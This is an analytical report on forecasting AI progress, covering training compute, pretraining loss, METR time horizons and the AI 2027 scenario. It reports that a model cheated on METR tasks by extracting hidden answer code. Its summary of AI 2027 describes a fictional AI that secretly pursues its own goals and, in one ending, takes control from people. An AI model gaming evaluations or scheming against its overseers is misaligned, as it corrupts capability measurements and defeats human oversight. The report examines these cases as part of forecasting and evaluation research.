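The last column estimates total power by multiplying Epoch AI's figures by 1.2, the ratio of total power to computing power that its 2024 report used for AI data centres. By this estimate, Colossus 2 also reaches a gigawatt, and Abilene is too close to a gigawatt to tell whether it does.

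Other announcements are harder to count. James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data centre in July but had switched on only part of it. Chips can also arrive before the electricity needed to run them. According to Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, SpaceXAI planned to have 1.44 million chips in operation by the end of the year but was still building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online.

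Google is missing from the top of Epoch AI's list partly because it spreads its equipment over neighbouring campuses. The research firm SemiAnalysis groups these campuses and ranks two Google clusters first. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* gives an estimate of over a gigawatt for the cluster in Columbus, Ohio, about half of it for AI. Google has probably trained models across several sites before, so the largest single building or campus is an imperfect guide to the largest possible training run.

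### Has any run exceeded GPT-4.5?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. A year later, AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, but it had "extremely wide uncertainty". It judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that other measures of compute were mostly growing as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario. It also thought that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were probably built on the same base model, which is the network produced by pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

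If they were right, the largest training run did not grow in a year when, on trend, it would have quadrupled. Companies were using their chips for reinforcement learning instead, because it gave them larger gains per dollar.

Leading developers have not published the training compute of their 2026 models, and there is no reliable outside estimate. The hardware for a much larger training run clearly existed by autumn. The best public evidence that OpenAI used it for such a run is indirect and comes from a record of how well its base models predict text.

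### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

OpenAI published the record on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use the measure to compare models and agree on safety standards.

The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next token. The tester calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "chocolate", then averages this value over the tokens of a long text.

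OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

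The slow early period makes the later fall in loss look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. This would be expected if OpenAI kept reusing an old base model.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. By gw's account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, gained the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once, and could then do several larger runs with computing power it already had. If so, the fast rate partly reflects catching up and should not last. From GPT-4's release to November 2026, the average fall was about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

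The measurement may be slightly off. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions a concern that GPT-4o divides text into different tokens from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the chart understates progress before 2025. This would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

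GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss, and GPT-6.2's is far lower. A larger training run is one obvious way to lower the loss, and gw's account assumes several larger runs. But better algorithms or data would also lower it, and Raschka would still like to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. At least one run in 2026 therefore probably used more compute than GPT-4.5, but no known run has clearly done so.

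### What more compute buys

Epoch AI's trend projection puts the largest training run of 2027 at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even if that figure proves exactly right, it would do little to settle disagreements about what AI will be able to do, because better algorithms reach a lower loss with the same compute, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability.

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example of models whose capabilities differ more than their pretraining losses suggest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve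 on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned of drawbacks in using it as a limit on AI development.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests how much methods other than pretraining have contributed to AI progress. It compares progress on four measures before and after reasoning models appeared. On three of them, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

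Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* looks at models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models were equally good, scores on the index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% interval: 35% to 75%). That would mean about half of recent progress did not need a lower pretraining loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

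FrontierMath scores kept climbing through 2025, although the AI Futures Project guesses that the largest training run did not grow in the year after GPT-4.5. If that guess is right, a forecaster who knew this in advance might have predicted a plateau. Compute still mattered, because companies used more of it for reinforcement learning and experiments, but the size of the largest run doesn't reflect most of that increase.

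### How well compute questions can be resolved

Forecasting questions about data centres can be settled fairly well because large buildings and power stations are hard to hide. The rules must specify whether cooling counts, whether neighbouring campuses count as one site, and whether the equipment must be running. They must also allow for late evidence, because Epoch AI gets new images and filings only intermittently. It dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it, so the answer to a question about a particular month could depend on a guess.

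In July 2026 Epoch AI's data centre database had more than 60 large sites, finished or under construction. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that these account for only about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. This makes the world total harder to estimate from the database, and chip sales are a better basis for questions about it.

Forecasts about training runs are the hardest to check, because Epoch AI's count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP includes only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. If the count is well below 30 at the start of 2027, companies may have done fewer large runs than expected or may just have disclosed less about them. A forecasting question could use Epoch AI's estimate to decide the outcome. That would give a definite answer, but forecasters would then be predicting Epoch AI's judgement as well as the training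 run.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference. No single training run can use more than a developer's total, but the totals don't show how computing power is divided among runs.

Pretraining loss may now be a better subject for forecasting questions than compute. For example, a site could ask whether OpenAI will report a loss below 0.70 on the same test text by the end of 2027. From 0.76 in November 2026, the loss would fall to about 0.74 by then at the old rate and about 0.59 at the new one, so people who expect the acceleration to last should give very different odds from those who don't. The question would work only if OpenAI kept publishing the figure and didn't change the test. It would also have to be limited to one company, since Mowshowitz notes that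 differences in tokens and training data make losses hard to compare between developers.

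## Extrapolating benchmark scores and task length

Even a correct forecast of training compute is not enough to predict what the resulting models will be able to do, so many forecasters extrapolate measurements of ability. They need a scale on which progress is fairly steady, which makes percentage scores a bad choice.

### Why low scores are easy to misread

Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve based on the difference between the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every six months, successive scores on a set of equally hard problems might be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The equal improvements in ability add 3 points at the first step but 23 at each of the middle ones. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores will expect to wait about 15 more steps for 50%, instead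 of the three it takes.

AI performance on freelance work also rose faster than a straight-line projection. In October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real paid jobs, to a professional standard. In April 2026, AI was still failing more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). A straight line through 2.5% and 5% would have reached about 8% by November 2026, when Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

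MIT FutureTech nevertheless disputes the view that AI usually gains abilities in surges, going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. One benchmark can't settle this dispute, but it shows that a low score is poor evidence that high scores are far off.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, a scale with no upper limit, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The procedure for measuring it has four steps:

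- METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. A program can score each one automatically.
- Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If METR has no successful attempt to use, a researcher estimates the length.
- An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, attempts each task about six to eight times. Each attempt passes or fails.
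- METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours. It would also complete about 20% of tasks that take a person 120 hours, if the curve held that far.

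A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not the AI. METR says in the FAQ to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people it timed were new to each project, as a new employee or freelancer would be, so someone who knew the code might need much less than two hours.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

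Forecasters rely heavily on this measure. The AI Futures Project has used it to forecast when coding will be automated. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the project as calling the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### What version 1.1 changed

METR (2026) released version 1.1 on 29 January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had human completion times for only five of those and estimated the rest. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by the UK AI Security Institute, and the move made little difference to most results.

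METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the 50% horizons, with 95% intervals for the new version:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
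| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |

The estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, but METR had not retested the oldest models. The models themselves had not changed, so these differences show how much the measured pace depends on the choice of tasks.

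### How much the doubling time matters

AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. If the horizon starts at about five hours and doubles every *d* months, it would be 5 × 2^(13/*d*) hours 13 months later, at the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
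| 7 months | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 48 hours |
| 3.5 months | 66 hours |
| 89 days | about 110 hours |

The top and bottom rows use doubling times from the same METR post, but their projections differ sixfold after little more than a year. Fitting the trend from 2019 uses more years of data but includes a period when progress was slower. A fit starting in 2024 would reflect an acceleration sooner, but the result would depend on a handful of models.

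The starting point is also uncertain. With a four-month doubling time, the version 1.1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 would grow to 27–116 hours, about as wide as the range in the table.

Forecasters had reason to be wary of the faster trends. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the task horizon at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, fell far short of this, and he concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

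### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks later, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate implies that the horizon more than doubled in the two and a half months since Opus 4.5, but the interval is also compatible with almost no growth.

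Cotra, who by then worked at METR, gave more weight to individual results than to the 12-hour figure, which she did not take literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that she counted as longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, but they worked from unusually precise specifications.

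On 5 March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. The horizon was 12 hours in early February, so even doubling every seven months would bring it to 35 hours by the end of the year, which supports raising the forecast. Doubling every four months would bring it to 78 hours, and reaching 100 would require doubling about every three and a half months.

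Cotra also questioned whether the concept makes sense for tasks that take weeks. A month-long software project can be divided fairly well among several people, but an hour of debugging can't, because each action depends on the one before. If long projects were just many shorter tasks, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. A colleague of hers suggested measuring long tasks by how long a large team would need.

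In January Cotra had also made ten predictions about specific achievements. There were two in each of five fields, an easier one with about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and a harder one with about 20%. She scored them on Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August:

| Field | 80% prediction | Result | 20% prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not yet |
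| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or an excellent visual novel | Not yet |
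| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. The number of predictions that had come true is less striking. Her probabilities implied that about four of the easier predictions and one of the harder ones would come true by the end of December, and by mid-August three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones had. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

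The wording of one prediction made its outcome ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the paper themselves. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considers the prediction met in spirit.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is another scale without a ceiling. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by fitting logistic curves like the one above to published scores. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale when older ones are saturated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

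Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves for each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later data. It fitted the curve to only the early models, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. Across the three measures other than WeirdML, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and a less steep one for other models.

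Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The data fit both a single shift to a faster steady trend and a continuing acceleration, which give very different forecasts for 2027. Epoch AI attributes the speedup to reasoning models, but developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months, and the study can't separate these causes.

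A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, which give models only five attempts at each problem and no external tools. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

Later ECI scores may show a second acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6 after two months, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Growth rose 1.86-fold if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, but one model isn't enough to tell which is right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, with more data, estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing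 about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period already includes the first year of reasoning models.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Much of the criticism of METR's trend concerns the small number of tasks behind it. The best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had 14 tasks in that range. Version 1.1 added longer tasks, but METR (2026) still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

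The human times are also rough. METR found that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

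Errors in the human task times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task took half as long as listed, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would vary with task length and could distort the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

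The same proportional increase in the time tasks take humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that some of the growth in time horizons after GPT-4 was easier to achieve than it looked, but the finding does not apply to growth beyond 30 minutes.

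A model's estimated 50% time horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

### Saturation and cheating

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by early 2026 the best models failed too few. METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and Understanding AI quotes Rein calling the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

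Cheating then made the results harder still to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
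|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A forecasting question about the longest horizon would need to name the task suite and specify how to treat cheating.

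### Well-specified tests and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a checkable result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tried to measure the gap with data from inside OpenAI and Google. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam's 80% horizons on real tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizon.

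The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The longer horizons are converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR on the same models, and Anthropic, which published less data, may be ahead. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success overall. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

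*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest results, an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR nevertheless describes Claude Opus 5.5's level as borderline above the bar, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

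Faisal reports that, on tasks with checkable answers, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week, and that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR therefore still treats the trend as informative, but most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the direction of growth. If a week means 40 working hours, the horizon had reached the top of Cotra's January range with a month of the year left, but was still well below her March guess of 100 hours.

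## How the AI 2027 scenario was built and what it predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast to use METR's time-horizon trend, is a month-by-month story of how AI could go from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has the best all-time record on a forecasting platform run by RAND, a research organisation. Their co-authors are Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy, Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story came out on 3 April 2025 with several research supplements, and the ones on compute, timelines and takeoff explain most of its numbers.

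### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever real developer is ahead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its model Agent-1 helps it improve algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China's leaders respond that summer by starting to merge the country's AI research into a national effort. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2.

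In March 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which codes better than any person. The company runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research speeds up only fourfold, because the copies still have to wait for experiments to finish. By June OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month.

Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at tasks far more than honesty, so it has acquired goals of its own and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

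The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI takes control from people. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* notes that this path could lead to human extinction by 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops using Agent-4, goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and builds a superintelligence that stays under human control. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* says its authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and then looked for a more hopeful path from the same point. They don't recommend either ending as a plan.

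AI 2027 was written one period at a time, with each period following from the last, then scrapped and written again the same way. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

### A likely year, but earlier than the medians

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, the authors still considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030, while the story puts it in March 2027.

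Lifland also says that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives readers specific claims to test. The authors wanted the most plausible story they could write at their chosen level of detail, so some parts may be unlikely even if the general direction is right.

AI Futures Project had more confidence in the scenario up to the end of 2026. That part mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, AI's contribution to its own development drives events. AI Futures Project thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

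### Chips and training runs

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated that the world had AI chips with the computing power of 10 million H100s in March 2025 and would have the equivalent of 100 million by December 2027. His growth rate of 2.25-fold a year assumes that chips of a given size get 1.35 times as powerful each year and that manufacturers produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He expected the supply of fast memory, and of the packaging that connects it to processors, to limit production.

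Dean also expected the leading company's share of this computing power to rise from 5–10% to 15–20%. That would give it 15–20 million H100-equivalents, about 40 times as much as at the end of 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, close to the 1.6 million that Dean's table implies for that winter.

| Model | Training period | World total (H100-equivalents) | Company's share | Part used for training | Training compute (FLOP) |
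|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 10²⁸ more |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 10²⁸ more |

The training compute figure for Agent-1 is easy to reproduce. Nine per cent of 18 million chips, multiplied by 40%, is about 650,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training runs at 30% of that speed for eight months, or 21 million seconds, the total is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

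Agent-1 and Agent-2 are five to seven times as large as the largest training runs projected from Epoch AI's trend for 2026 and 2027, partly because Dean assigns all of the company's training capacity to a single model for most of a year, while real companies train several.

In 2027 OpenBrain shifts chips from serving customers to research. In Dean's forecast, the share of its compute used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027, while the share used to serve customers falls from 33% to 13%. Running the AI researchers takes only 6%. By then OpenBrain has plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to run the experiments they propose.

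### Two ways to date the Superhuman Coder

The first milestone in the scenario is the Superhuman Coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as AI that would let a company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to be good at deciding which experiments are worth running.

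One method extends METR's trend, using the 80% time horizon:

- The starting point is 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- The forecaster chooses a horizon that would be long enough. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the very best.
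- The horizon doubles every 4.5 months at first, with a range of 2.5 to 9 months.
- Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that doublings get slower.
- Making the system fast and cheap enough adds about four months. Companies have better models than they have released, which takes off about one.
- AI tools speed up research along the way, which brings the date closer.

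Before the last two adjustments, Lifland's median values imply 16.3 doublings to go from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each. At 4.5 months each, the doublings take 73 months and end in April 2031. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, they take 37 months and end in April 2028. Jurkovic's lower threshold needs only about ten doublings, which take 45 months at a constant pace or 29 if they get shorter. The full simulation draws new values from the ranges thousands of times.

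The other method starts from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning problems that also appeared in the AI 2025 survey. Lifland and Jurkovic count it as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person could reach with eight hours per problem. They then estimate how much progress it would take to close each gap between the benchmark and the real job. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

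| What the AI must learn to do after saturating RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work on an AI company's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
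| Do all this much faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters have missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The calendar time is shorter than these sums because research in the simulation speeds up as the AI closes the gaps. Lifland assumed algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast by the time a Superhuman Coder arrived, and Jurkovic assumed 5.5 times. The last row of the next table adds each forecaster's judgement about things outside the models, such as wars and recessions.

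| Median for a Superhuman Coder, April 2025 (80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Adding up the gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### A curve that reaches infinity

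In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of this model and its code. Much of the critique concerns the curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings last 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and their total never exceeds 45 months, however many there are. On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a fraction of a second.

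Someone else tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because about half of the simulated futures use other curves, in which a shorter starting horizon delays arrival. The accelerating curve therefore sets the most likely date almost regardless of how capable AI is today, but it affects the median less.

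The physicist found the reasons for choosing this curve weak. One was that moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than moving from one-day to two-day tasks, but this may not hold for AI. Another was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. But if older models were finished long before their release, the real time between models was longer than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland and Jurkovic now mark this argument as mistaken.

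METR's data did not resolve the question either. The physicist fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the time horizons of the 11 models METR had measured. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one curve had gone to infinity and the other had reached a horizon of only a few months.

The second method had a different weakness. Its description includes a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores that predicts saturation in 2026, but the simulation never uses that curve. The forecasters instead entered their own ranges for the saturation date, and Lifland's ran to 2031. *Comments on AI 2027* raises the more general objection that forecasters tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. The allowance for missed gaps covers these only if it is large enough, and Jurkovic's was three months.

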